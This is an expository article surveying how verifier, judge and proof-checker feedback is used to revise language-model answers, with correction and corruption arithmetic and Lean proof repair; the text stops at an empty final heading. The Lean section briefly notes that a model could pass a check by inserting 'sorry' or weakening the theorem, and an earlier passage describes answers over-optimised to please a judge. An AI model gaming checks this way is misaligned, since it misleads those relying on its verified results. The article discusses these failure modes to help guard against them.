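# Verifier and Judge Feedback for Revising Language Model Answers

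## What a critique-and-revision loop consists of

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that writes replies to a user's text. Its first reply is often wrong or incomplete. One way to improve it without retraining the model is to check the reply, tell the model what is wrong and ask for another. Coding assistants routinely do this when they change a program, run the tests and use the error messages to change it again. Researchers have tried the same procedure on mathematical proofs, database queries, diagrams and ordinary prose.

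The loop has four parts, starting with an *answer*. A *check* determines whether the answer is good enough. If it is not, a *critique* explains in words what is wrong and, often, how to fix it. The model then writes a *revision*, a new answer based on the earlier one and the feedback on it. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the early work, compares the model that produces the output to a patient, the critic that diagnoses it to a doctor, and the refiner that repairs it to a treatment. A single language model can fill all three roles with different prompts (the text that instructs the model), or a separate program can fill each one.

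Every loop also needs a stopping rule. Most designs stop when the answer passes the check or after a fixed number of rounds. In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) had models edit drawings written in TikZ, a language that produces diagrams from code. Their loop stopped when the check gave a perfect score or after five rounds. A loop with this kind of rule depends heavily on the check, because an answer that wrongly passes in the first round gets no further revision.

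Instead of revising an answer that fails a check, a system can *resample*, which means asking the model for a new answer without showing it the earlier one or any feedback. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, adds a third option, rolling back to an earlier partial solution and continuing from there. Resampling is the natural comparison for any revision loop because both make extra calls to the model, and a loop that beats the first answer may do so only because it had extra tries.

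### A failing test and a three-item checklist

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model's first answer sorts the list and returns the element in the middle position. A small test suite calls the function on the list 7, 1, 3 and expects 3, which the function returns. The suite then calls it on 1, 2, 3, 4 and expects 2.5. The function returns 3, so the test fails, and the test runner prints the input, the expected value and the actual one. A model uses this output to write a critique, which explains that a list of even length has two middle elements and that the function must average them. The revision adds the missing case, both tests pass and the loop stops.

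A *verifier* is anything that decides whether an answer is right. The test runner is a *formal verifier*, a program with fixed rules. A language model that read the function and judged whether it was correct would be a *model verifier*.

Now suppose a user has taken ibuprofen every day for three weeks for back pain and asks whether that is all right. No program can settle whether a reply is correct, and many quite different replies would be good. A doctor might instead write down what a good reply should do:

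1. say that three weeks is too long to go on without medical advice;
2. mention conditions and medicines that raise the risk, such as stomach ulcers, kidney disease or blood thinners;
3. name warning signs that call for urgent care, such as black stools.

The model's first answer recommends seeing a doctor after this long and suggests taking the tablets with food. A second language model compares the answer with the list, marks the first item as met and the other two as missing, and explains this in a critique. The revision adds both points, so all three items pass and the loop stops.

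The second model here is a *judge*, a language model that assesses answers to tasks with no mechanical test of correctness. The list is a *checklist*, a set of separate criteria for one task, sometimes weighted. Many papers call it a rubric. One of the checks that Reux and colleagues tried is similar. A model first lists the properties that the finished picture should have, then judges each one separately in a new context, and the score is the average of those judgments.

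The two rounds look alike, but only one of them relies on a judge's interpretation. Two judges could disagree about whether "check with your pharmacist if you take anything else" satisfies the second item, but not about whether 3 equals 2.5. A reply could also meet all three items and still recommend a dangerous dose, because no item mentions the dose.

### How a check goes wrong

If the median example lacked its second test, the faulty function would pass. This is a *false acceptance*, in which the check passes a wrong answer. If the test were present but its expected value were mistyped as 2, a correct function would fail. This is a *false rejection*, a term that also covers complaints about nonexistent faults, as when a judge objects to a missing warning that the reply contains. A false acceptance ends the loop too early, while a false rejection sends a good answer back for an unnecessary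 revision that may make it worse.

A verifier is *sound* if it never falsely accepts an answer under its own rules. For example, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, used the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and their verifier evaluates the proposed expression. But a sound proof checker can still certify a proof of the wrong theorem if someone translated the original problem badly into formal language, and a test suite establishes only that a program passes those tests.

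Two rates describe the effect of revision. The *correction rate* is the share of initially wrong answers that a round of revision makes right, and the *corruption rate* is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) gives counts for both, over loops of up to three rounds, for a system that answers questions about road crashes by querying a database. Without a loop, the system got 242 of 300 questions right. A loop with a plain model judge corrected 2 of the 58 wrong answers and made 2 of the right ones wrong. The judge had accepted many wrong answers, so those never received a critique. When the judge had background knowledge and the model received the query's results along with the critique, the loop corrected 10 answers and made 1 wrong.

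### How much the feedback contains

Feedback can be a *bare verdict* ("incorrect"), a *located error* ("wrong on the list 1, 2, 3, 4") or a *full critique*, which explains the fault and usually proposes a repair. *FormalRx* (2026) compares the two extremes for translating mathematical problems into formal language. The model receives either just a verdict that its translation is wrong or the type of error, its location and a corrected statement. More detail does not always help. In *VerifiAgent* (2025), models that edited their earlier answers did best with the bare verdict on logic and commonsense questions, but gained slightly from fuller feedback on mathematics.

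The form of the feedback also affects how it can be used. A verdict or score is a number, which suits training, while a critique in words suits a model that is about to revise its answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) separates the two uses by how long the effect lasts. Feedback at answering time improves only that answer, while feedback at training time changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and so affects every later answer. For example, a coding agent can revise a patch until the tests pass, and its developers can later train the model on the records of its successes and failures.

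Much of that training is *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, and each attempt receives a numerical rating called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the highly rated ones more likely.

Both uses risk *over-optimisation*, where revising or training answers to please a judge raises their score while their real quality stalls or falls. The ibuprofen reply, for example, could score higher by adding so many warnings that the reader misses the advice to see a doctor. Detecting this requires a *held-out grader*, a human or model whose verdicts did not guide the revision or training.

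### The first systems, 2023–2024

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used the same model for every step in the loop. They prompted it for an answer, then for feedback on that answer, and then for a revision, with all earlier answers and feedback attached. Worked examples in the prompts steered the model towards feedback that was "actionable" (containing a concrete step likely to help) and "specific" (pointing to the phrases to change). The loop ran for at most four rounds.

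On open-ended tasks this appeared to work well. For dialogue replies, raters who did not know which reply was which preferred the refined one 47.6% of the time and the original 19.7%, though the raters were the paper's own authors. On mathematical word problems it made almost no difference. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. For 94% of the mathematical answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When the loop included outside information about which answers were wrong, GPT-3.5 gained 4.8 points. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures in mathematics and code optimisation by hand. The feedback gave the wrong location for the error in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model mishandled good feedback in only 6%.

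In the acronym-writing task, a change that helped on one criterion could hurt on another, so the successive versions in one example scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. Checklists have the same problem. The obvious remedy is to return the best-scoring version instead of the last one, provided the scores reflect quality.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the work among three roles. An "actor" attempts the task, an "evaluator" scores the attempt, and a "self-reflection" model turns a pass or fail into a short written lesson for the next try. For programming, the model wrote its own tests, up to six per problem. The method raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, but lowered it from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, a similar benchmark. The tests account for much of the difference between the two benchmarks. Among programs that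 passed all of their self-written tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP.

A smaller experiment tested the system with different parts removed on 50 hard Rust programming problems. The base model solved 60% and the full system 68%. With tests but no written reflection, the system solved 60%. With reflection but no tests, it solved 52%, because the model could not tell when to stop and damaged programs that already worked. Eight points is only four problems here, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but the explanation for the drop is plausible.

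*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) added outside tools to the loop. The model still writes the critique, but only after consulting a search engine for factual questions or a Python interpreter for mathematics. On three question-answering sets, search raised ChatGPT's average F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) by 7.7 points over its first answers, compared with 2.3 points for the same loop without search. The interpreter helped less, with ChatGPT's score on one set of mathematical problems rising from 72.5% to 78.2% with it and to 77.0% without it. The largest effect was on toxic language, where the measured probability of a toxic continuation dropped from 19% to 4%, but the same scoring service both guided those revisions and graded the results.

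By then the results were pulling in different directions, with Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reporting that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, went back over the literature up to May 2024 and asked what each experiment had allowed the loop to know. Some successes had used information that no real system would have. In its question-answering test, for instance, *Reflexion* compared each attempt with the reference answer. Others had started from needlessly poor first answers: *Self-Refine* used weak or even mistaken examples in some of its opening prompts, which left easy gains for the revision to pick up. (Terminology is a trap in this literature. Shinn and colleagues use "false positive" for a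 wrong program that passes its tests, whereas Kamoi and colleagues write of "false-positive correction" when a loop changes an answer that was already right.)

Excluding such cases, Kamoi and colleagues found no major work in which a model corrected itself on general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to write. Correction had worked with reliable outside feedback, such as that from code interpreters, and when developers had trained models for the purpose, often on more than 100,000 examples. It had also worked on a few tasks whose answers split into parts that are easy to check, such as a list of politicians born in New York. These findings are about the models of early 2024. A later addition to the survey notes o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to recognise and repair its own mistakes.

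The survey's diagnosis was that models could revise their answers given reliable feedback, but that producing this feedback was the bottleneck. That diagnosis has held up better than the survey's conclusions about particular models. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of much later work, reaches the same conclusion from dozens of papers: "the refinement loop is only as good as the feedback channel". Researchers therefore shifted their attention from how to word revision prompts to where the feedback comes from.

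Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 graph-colouring problems, in which linked points must not share a colour. Its first answers were right 16% of the time. When GPT-4 checked and criticised its own answers, accuracy fell to 2%, and in a separate test it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. When a sound program checked the answers instead, accuracy rose to 38% if GPT-4 was told only whether its answer was right, and to 34% if it was given a complete list of errors. Resampling up to 15 times and using the same program to pick out a correct answer reached 40%, so the critiques added nothing on this task. Stechly and colleagues take this to be the general pattern, but their results for Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, fit it less well. Accuracy there was 60% when GPT-4 was told only whether its answer was right, 68% with resampling, and 87% with feedback that named the first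 faulty step.

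## Working out whether a round of revision will help

Revision raises accuracy in some experiments and lowers it in others, and much of the difference depends on how many answers were right to begin with. When most answers are already right, revision has few errors to correct and many chances to introduce new ones, so the same reviser can raise accuracy on hard tasks and lower it on easy ones.

### Corrections against corruptions

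Suppose a model gets a share p₀ of its answers right and then revises all of them. Revision corrects a fraction c of the wrong answers (the correction rate), which adds (1 − p₀)c to the accuracy. It corrupts a fraction γ of the right ones (the corruption rate), which takes away p₀γ. If p₁ is the accuracy afterwards, then

p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

This holds exactly for any set of answers, provided the same rule decides what counts as right before and after revision. Accuracy rises only if c/γ is larger than p₀/(1 − p₀), the initial ratio of right answers to wrong ones. So c/γ must exceed 3 for a model that starts at 75% accuracy and 19 for one that starts at 95%. At 95%, a corruption rate above 1 in 19 (about 5.3%) rules out any gain, even if revision repairs every wrong answer. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use the same inequality as a stopping rule, under which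 the model revises again only while the inequality holds.

Two results from Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, show how much the effect of revision depends on a model's starting accuracy. Zhang asked 29 models with downloadable parameters to reconsider their answers without any new information. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and corrupted 19.1% of its right ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35.0% but corrupted only 5.4%. The small model still gained 25.5 points while the large one lost 1.1, because the small model started at 17.4% accuracy and the large one at 89.3%. Llama-3.1-8B normally scores far above 17.4% on GSM8K when it can write out its working, so many of its corrections were probably second chances to produce a usable answer.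 Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, counted corrected and corrupted answers on 500 arithmetic problems. One model solved each problem alone, then solved it again with another model's worked solution in view. Llama 3.2, given solutions by Mistral, corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but corrupted 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 0.838 to 0.674. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of 327 wrong answers and corrupted 10 of 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 0.346 to 0.852. The second model's solution did not point out faults, as an ordinary critique would, but the same calculation applies. To break even, Llama's correction rate had to be about 5.2 times its corruption rate, and it was only 1.5 times. Mistral's had to be only 0.5 times, and it was 14 times. Mistral had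 both a higher correction rate and a lower corruption rate than Llama, so the two cases differed in more than starting accuracy.

Most publications report only the accuracy before and after revision, which isn't enough to fully determine the correction and corruption rates. Reitich shows how much one can still infer, using the finding of Huang and colleagues that GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 on GSM8K to 183 after reviewing its own work. GPT-4 must have corrupted 8 more answers than it corrected. Only 9 answers were wrong to begin with, so it corrected between 0 and 9 and corrupted between 8 and 17. The corruption rate was therefore between 4% and 9%, while the correction rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

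In a second version of the experiment, Huang and colleagues used the reference answers to keep GPT-4 from revising any right answer, and the score rose to 195. No right answers could be lost, so GPT-4 must have corrected exactly four of its nine mistakes. The comparison with the unguided score of 183 is slightly uneven, because this version allowed up to two rounds and that score came after one, but a second unguided round lowered the score further, to 178. GPT-4 could evidently correct some of its mistakes, but in the unguided version it spoiled more right answers than it corrected wrong ones.

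Multiple-choice questions exaggerate both effects. On CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of self-review. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options look plausible enough that asking the model to reconsider pushes it towards one of them. The same model reached 89.7% when the reference answers were used to decide when to stop revising, but telling a model that its answer is wrong also gives it a large hint when only a few options remain.

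The wording of the revision request also affects the rates of correction and corruption. Zhang tested five instructions on the same first answers from 11 models on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction to check the answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it lowered accuracy the least. Instructions that pushed the model to switch increased corruptions more than corrections.

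### Revising only what a verifier rejects

Most practical loops revise only the answers that fail a check. Let s be the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects and f the share of right answers that it rejects. Of the rejected answers, revision mends a fraction r of the wrong ones and breaks a fraction b of the right ones. A correction now requires both a rejection and a successful repair, so c = s·r, and likewise γ = f·b. The change in accuracy is

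(1 − p₀)·s·r − p₀·f·b

If a verifier catches 70% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of right ones, and a reviser fixes 40% of the wrong answers it receives and breaks 30% of the right ones, then c is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and γ is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Starting from 80% accuracy, a round of revision adds 5.6 points (0.2 × 0.28) and removes 2.4 (0.8 × 0.03), for a gain of 3.2. Starting from 95%, it adds 1.4 points and removes 2.85, for a loss of 1.45.

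The obvious improvement is a verifier that catches more mistakes, but at 95% this does not rescue the loop. Even if the verifier caught every wrong answer, the round would still lose 0.85 points. Halving the false rejections to 5% brings it almost exactly to break-even. For a model that is already good, a verifier that rarely complains without cause is worth more than one that misses nothing. (How to measure a judge's error rates is the subject of a later section.)

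The rates r and b apply only to rejected answers. A model given a detailed complaint about a nonexistent fault may well damage a right answer more often than a model merely asked to look again. Rates from an experiment that revised every answer are therefore a poor guide to a loop that revises only the answers a verifier rejects.

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) test a system in which a model writes its reasoning in separate steps, judges its own result, finds the first faulty step and starts again from just before it. Across eight models and six benchmarks, the models rejected 75.7% of wrong answers and 25.1% of right ones. The full loop corrected 10.8% of initially wrong answers and corrupted 3.9% of initially right ones. Samanta and colleagues describe this as fixing more than it breaks, which is true of the rates.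 At those rates, though, the number of right answers would rise only if the model's initial accuracy was below about 73%, and would fall if it was higher.

### GPT-4 as its own verifier

The fullest comparison of self-checking with a reliable verifier comes from the study behind the graph-colouring figures in the previous section. Its conference version, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025), tested GPT-4 on 100 problems each from the Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with obscured names for the actions and objects. The loop ran for up to 15 rounds, and each new prompt contained all earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

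GPT-4 either checked its own answers or received feedback from a program that never accepts a wrong answer or rejects a correct one, so f was zero. Depending on the condition, the program returned only a verdict, the first error, or every error. In another condition, GPT-4 resampled until the program accepted an answer, up to 15 or 25 times. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program, verdict only | Program, first error | Program, all errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
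|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

GPT-4's error rates as a verifier explain most of the results in the self-checking column. In graph colouring, it rejected nearly all correct answers and 93.5% of wrong ones, so its verdicts carried no useful information. In Mystery Blocksworld, it rejected 97.1% of correct answers and 99.5% of wrong ones. In Blocksworld, it rejected 81.5% of wrong plans but only 15.5% of correct ones, and self-checking raised accuracy by 15 points.

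The Game of 24 is harder to explain this way. GPT-4 rejected 89.6% of wrong expressions and only 20.7% of right ones, which should have left room for large gains over the initial 5%. But the loop ends at the first acceptance. If each check has a 10.4% chance of passing a wrong answer and the checks are independent, the chance of accepting a wrong answer within 15 rounds is about 80%. The critiques were also poor. Without more specific instructions, GPT-4 tended to suggest incorrect answers, and in some cases it correctly calculated that an expression came to 24 but still marked it wrong.

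Resampling recovered most of the gain from the program's feedback, and with 25 attempts it beat every form of feedback on all the tasks except Blocksworld. The extra attempts take little compute because the prompt does not grow. But when Stechly and colleagues took the most common of 15 answers instead of using the program to choose, the scores were 6%, 14%, 42% and 4%, about the same as for one attempt. With 100 problems per task, differences of a few points mean little, though the gap in Blocksworld is much larger than that. A later section compares revision with resampling in more detail.

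These results all come from one version of GPT-4 released in June 2023, and the models in Huang and colleagues' experiments are about as old. The accounting still applies to newer models, but the rates do not. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark in which models must use software tools under complex constraints, reports correction rates for more recent models. With detailed feedback on their errors, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36%, every other model corrected less than 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 18.57%. Letting a model reason at length before correcting helped some models and hurt others. Even with a repair rate of 65%, the worked example above at 95% accuracy would still lose about 0.6 points, because the false rejections would not change.

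*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a benchmark covering commonsense, mathematics and code, is more favourable to self-correction than Huang and colleagues were. Correction methods could raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but they added little for reasoning models and took a lot of time. If reasoning models start with higher accuracy, they have fewer mistakes to correct, so they would gain less even if they were no worse at correcting them.

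### Predicting which answers to revise

A verifier checks whether an answer is wrong, but the model may be unable to repair a wrong answer, and revising it is then a waste. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to predict from the first answer alone whether revision would help, using features such as the answer's format and the model's confidence in it. When a gate predicts that revision won't help, the model doesn't need to generate a second answer.

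For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, never revising gave 80.8%, always revising gave 72.3% and the gate gave 86.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the gate gave 43.6%, but always revising gave 43.0%, so the gate added almost nothing. The gate can also block useful revisions. When Qwen3-Coder-30B revised every answer on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning, its score rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the gate it stayed at 56.1%.

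Zhang then chose among the three policies separately for each model and task. In 10 of the 82 cases, the chosen policy still did worse than keeping the first answers. These results are exploratory because, for some saved results, Zhang could not confirm that the gate was trained and tested on separate examples. They are good evidence that a gate should be compared with both simple policies, but weaker evidence of how much a gate helps.

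### What happens over several rounds

If c and γ stay the same from round to round, each round turns an accuracy p into

p(1 − γ) + (1 − p)c

Accuracy stops changing when gains and losses cancel, which happens at p = c/(c + γ). Each round multiplies the distance from that level by 1 − c − γ. In the worked example, the level is 0.28/0.31, or about 90%, and each round leaves 69% of the distance. Over three rounds, accuracy that starts at 80% rises to 83.2%, 85.4% and 86.9%, while accuracy that starts at 95% falls to 93.6%, 92.6% and 91.9%. Under these assumptions, accuracy approaches the same level wherever it starts, so revision makes a model worse if its first answers are more accurate than that level.

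Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it with eight models on eight datasets. They measured the two rates in a single round and used them to calculate the whole accuracy curve. The calculated curve closely matched the results of five actual rounds. For Llama3-8B, both rates stayed nearly constant, and accuracy ended at the same level for starting accuracies set from 0% to 100%.

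Their loop suited the theory because the model saw only its latest answer, the prompt just repeated the question, and every answer went through every round. Many real loops keep the full history, add critiques and stop revising answers once they are accepted. The theory also starts with separate rates for each question, so using one pair of rates for the whole dataset is an extra assumption.

That assumption can be badly wrong. When Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 make fresh attempts at graph-colouring problems, it solved 16% on the first try. If every problem had the same 16% chance on each attempt, and the program kept any right answer, 15 attempts would solve about 93% of them. GPT-4 actually solved 40%, and ten more attempts added only four percentage points. It could solve some of the problems with repeated attempts but had almost no chance on the rest. A revision loop also fixes the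 easy mistakes first, so the correction rate among those that remain can be much lower than in the first round.

Samanta and colleagues found that with each round of their loop, models caught more of the wrong answers but also rejected a growing share of the right answers still in it. Selection probably explains part of this, because a right answer leaves the loop once the model accepts it, so those still present in later rounds are ones the model has doubted before.

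Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, proposes that better models make mistakes that are harder to repair, which Li calls the error-depth hypothesis. On 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5 started at 66.4% accuracy and corrected 26.8% of its errors in one pass, Claude 3 Haiku started at 70.4% and corrected 29.1%, and DeepSeek-Chat started at 94.0% and corrected 16.7%. With up to three rounds of checking and solving again, GPT-3.5 and Claude repaired 67.9% and 60.8% of their errors, roughly what they would have repaired if the one-pass rate had held in every round. DeepSeek would have repaired about 42% at its one-pass rate, but it repaired 20.0% and made no progress after the first round. Li attributes the difference to the kinds of errors the models made. Most of GPT-3.5's were calculation slips, whereas DeepSeek more often misread the problem or reasoned wrongly.

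If this holds generally, a higher starting accuracy makes revision less likely to help, because it both raises the ratio that revision needs and lowers the correction rate. But the evidence is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its 16.7% is 5 answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 35% that overlaps those of the other two models. The models classified their own errors, and Li did not measure corruption. In one counterexample, from Zhang's results, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B started at 79.5% on GSM8K and corrected 48.1% of its errors, more than the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The formula for repeated rounds is best used as a first estimate for a loop like Yang and colleagues', and the predicted final level needs checking against at least two or three real rounds.

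### Measuring both rates on one's own tasks

No published pair of rates is a safe substitute for a measurement, because the rates belong to a particular combination of model, prompt, feedback and task. The work is not difficult:

1. Collect tasks that resemble the intended use, and fix a rule for what counts as right. Apply the same rule before and after revision. It must not be the verdict of the verifier that guides the loop, or the measurement will inherit that verifier's mistakes.

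2. Generate the first answers once and save them. Run the exact revision step on them, including the right ones. If a verifier decides what to revise, record its verdicts too, so that s, f, r and b can each have their own estimate.

3. Count four outcomes: right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right and wrong to wrong. Then calculate c and γ. As a rough guide, a difference between corrections and corruptions stands out from chance only if it exceeds twice the square root of their sum. Zhang's Phi-4-reasoning-plus made 27 corrections and 31 corruptions on GSM8K, a difference of 4 where the guide asks for about 15.

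4. Check whether formatting produced the changes. In the same Phi-4 run, about half of the first answers came from reasoning that had hit its length limit. Another model, OLMo-3-7B, had exactly 533 right answers before and after. This looks like perfect stability, but the program that read its output kept the old answer by default whenever the model gave no clear decision, which happened 432 times.

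5. Look at the rates separately for different kinds of task. Reitich predicted accuracy after revision on arithmetic problems of varying complexity. A single pair of rates was off by 0.8 points when the mix of problems stayed the same and by 7.1 points when the test contained only one level of complexity. Separate rates for each level reduced the latter error to 3.8.

6. On tasks that played no part in the earlier steps, compare never revising, always revising and revising only what the verifier rejects. Include resampling with the same number of model calls.

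For a model that is already accurate, most of the testing effort should go into estimating γ from right answers. At 95% accuracy, an error of one point in γ shifts the predicted result 19 times as much as an error of one point in c. If γ is near 3%, a sample of 200 right answers leaves the net effect uncertain by more than two points either way, and 1,000 right answers reduce that to about one point. Wrong answers are scarce, but a team can collect them from a larger run and revise them separately, since c depends only on them.

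The measurement has to be repeated whenever the prompt or the feedback changes, even if the change looks like an improvement. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also contained material from Mistral that was meant to help, Llama broke 100.

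## Revising formal proofs with a proof checker

Within its limits of time and memory, a proof checker accepts every correct formal proof and rejects every faulty one, so only faulty proofs go back for revision. In the formula for selective revision, s is then 1 and f is 0, and the change in accuracy reduces to (1 − p₀)r, where r is the share of rejected proofs that the reviser fixes. A round of revision therefore cannot lower the score, but it can still waste time that the prover could have used for fresh attempts.

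### What Lean checks

Most recent work uses Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant (a program for writing and checking proofs). In Lean, a theorem is a type, meaning a specification that data must meet, and a proof is data that meets it, called a *proof term*. People and language models usually write *tactics* rather than proof terms. Each tactic is a short command that carries out one step, such as rewriting an expression or splitting a claim into cases. After each tactic, Lean updates the *proof state*, which lists the goals still to prove and the facts available for proving them. Lean builds the proof term from the tactics, and its *kernel*, a small trusted program, checks the term against the rules of the logic (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025, *ProofBridge*).

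A tactic that does not apply fails immediately with an error message. The tactics and the language model that chose them can be quite unreliable, because their mistakes can at worst produce a proof term that Lean's kernel rejects. If the kernel accepts the term, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, barring a bug in the kernel.

A revision loop should accept a proof only if it contains no `sorry` and leaves the theorem statement unchanged. Lean allows the word `sorry` in place of a missing proof and compiles the file with only a warning. A model could also change the theorem into an easier one.

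### Repairing one failed step

An error message gives a reviser the position of the failure, the proof state there and the reason. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the goal n + 0 = n, where n is a natural number. A model tries the tactic `rw [add_comm]`, which rewrites the goal using the rule a + b = b + a. In the example, Lean rejects it with the reason "motive is not type correct", meaning that the rewritten expression would not be well formed. (This message only shows the format. On this goal, Lean would swap the two terms and report 0 + n = n as unproved.) A second model receives the failed tactic, the goal and the message, and returns `rw [Nat.add_zero]`. This rule replaces n + 0 with n, so the goal becomes n = n, which Lean closes automatically. The proof state helps at least as much as the stated reason here, because the goal exactly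 matches a known library fact.

Deng and colleagues built this repair into a proof search. The search takes the most promising proof state found so far, looks up library theorems that may be relevant, and has a small language model propose K tactics. Lean runs each tactic, and every successful one adds a new state to explore. If a tactic fails, the repair model tries to fix it up to R times before the search drops it. The table gives the share of 1,990 theorems that each version proved, with the mean time per theorem in brackets.

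| Tactics sampled (K) | No repair | One repair | Up to three repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% (30 s) | 9.0% (30 s) | 9.4% (33 s) |
| 3 | 20.9% (55 s) | 23.8% (84 s) | 24.3% (97 s) |
| 5 | 29.9% (116 s) | 33.5% (192 s) | 34.0% (237 s) |
| 8 | 34.8% (200 s) | 38.7% (367 s) | 38.8% (486 s) |

Repair helped at every K, and the first repair gave 84–96% of the gain from three repairs. At K = 8, however, search with repair failed to prove six theorems that the plain search had proved, because repair used up the 600 seconds allowed for each theorem before the search reached those proofs.

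The advantage of repair disappears when running times are about equal. Sampling eight tactics (K = 8) without repair proved 34.8% of theorems in 200 seconds, while K = 5 with one repair proved 33.5% in 192 seconds. Compared with K = 5 without repair, adding one repair gains 3.6 points and takes 76 more seconds, while sampling three more tactics gains 4.9 points and takes 84 more seconds.

Deng and colleagues warn that theorems that reach the time limit inflate these means, so they also compared searches under the same time limit per theorem. With K = 8 in both searches, one repair gained 0.6 points under a 100-second limit and more under longer limits. But the search without repair used only a third of its 600 seconds on average, so it often ran out of tactics to try. A larger K might have used the spare time just as well, but the experiment didn't test any K above 8.

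On these figures, repair helps about as much as further sampling, much as resampling matched the sound program's feedback when GPT-4 coloured graphs. It makes sense to raise K first, since going from one tactic to three nearly triples the solve rate and adds 25 seconds, and then to add a single repair once more samples bring little improvement. A faster repair model would make repair more worthwhile, because the one used here has 4 billion parameters and is much slower than the model that proposes the tactics.

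### Which errors a repair mends

In the run with K = 8 and one repair, Lean rejected 89,634 tactics, and the repair model turned 6.2% of them into steps that Lean accepted. It did best on small local failures:

- 14.6% of tactics that ran but made no progress;
- 13.2% of attempts to apply a theorem that did not quite fit the goal;
- 11.0% of attempts to close an equation that does not hold simply by definition.

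It fixed only 1.8% of type mismatches, where an expression is of the wrong kind for its place, and 0.8% of timeouts and unfinished goals. It fixed just 2.0% of syntax errors, even though these seem easy to fix. A step that the checker accepts also may not help complete a proof. The 5,543 fixed tactics led to 83 newly proved theorems, or about one for every 67.

### Training on broken proofs

The repair model in that search came from *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Chess and colleagues, 2026). Public collections of Lean proofs contain almost no failed attempts, so Wang and colleagues made their own by damaging 39,492 correct proofs in four ways. They replaced a theorem used in the proof with a similar one, replaced tactics with related ones, or had a language model rewrite either a single line or everything after a certain line. They kept only the versions that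 Lean rejected. The resulting dataset, APRIL, has about 260,000 examples, each with a broken proof, Lean's error message, the proof state, the original proof and a written explanation of the fault.

After training on APRIL, a general 4-billion-parameter model repaired 27.4% of broken proofs in one try, up from 1.1%. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a specialised prover eight times as large, repaired 26.8% without this training. Training the 8-billion-parameter Goedel prover on APRIL raised its repair rate from 15.5% to 34.6%.

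Training helped the 8-billion-parameter Goedel prover repair swapped theorems and tactics much more than rewritten lines or passages. Its repair rate rose from 12.7% to 36.8% on swapped theorems and from 19.6% to 41.7% on swapped tactics. On single lines written by a language model, the rate fell slightly, from 20.0% to 18.5%, and on longer rewritten passages it rose only from 19.4% to 20.8%. The untrained 32-billion-parameter prover repaired 28.5% of the single lines and 32.6% of the longer passages. Swapped theorems make up 59.5% of the data, so the overall average largely measures how well a model undoes an artificial substitution. The rewritten lines and passages look more like the mistakes a prover makes by itself.

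### Revising whole proofs

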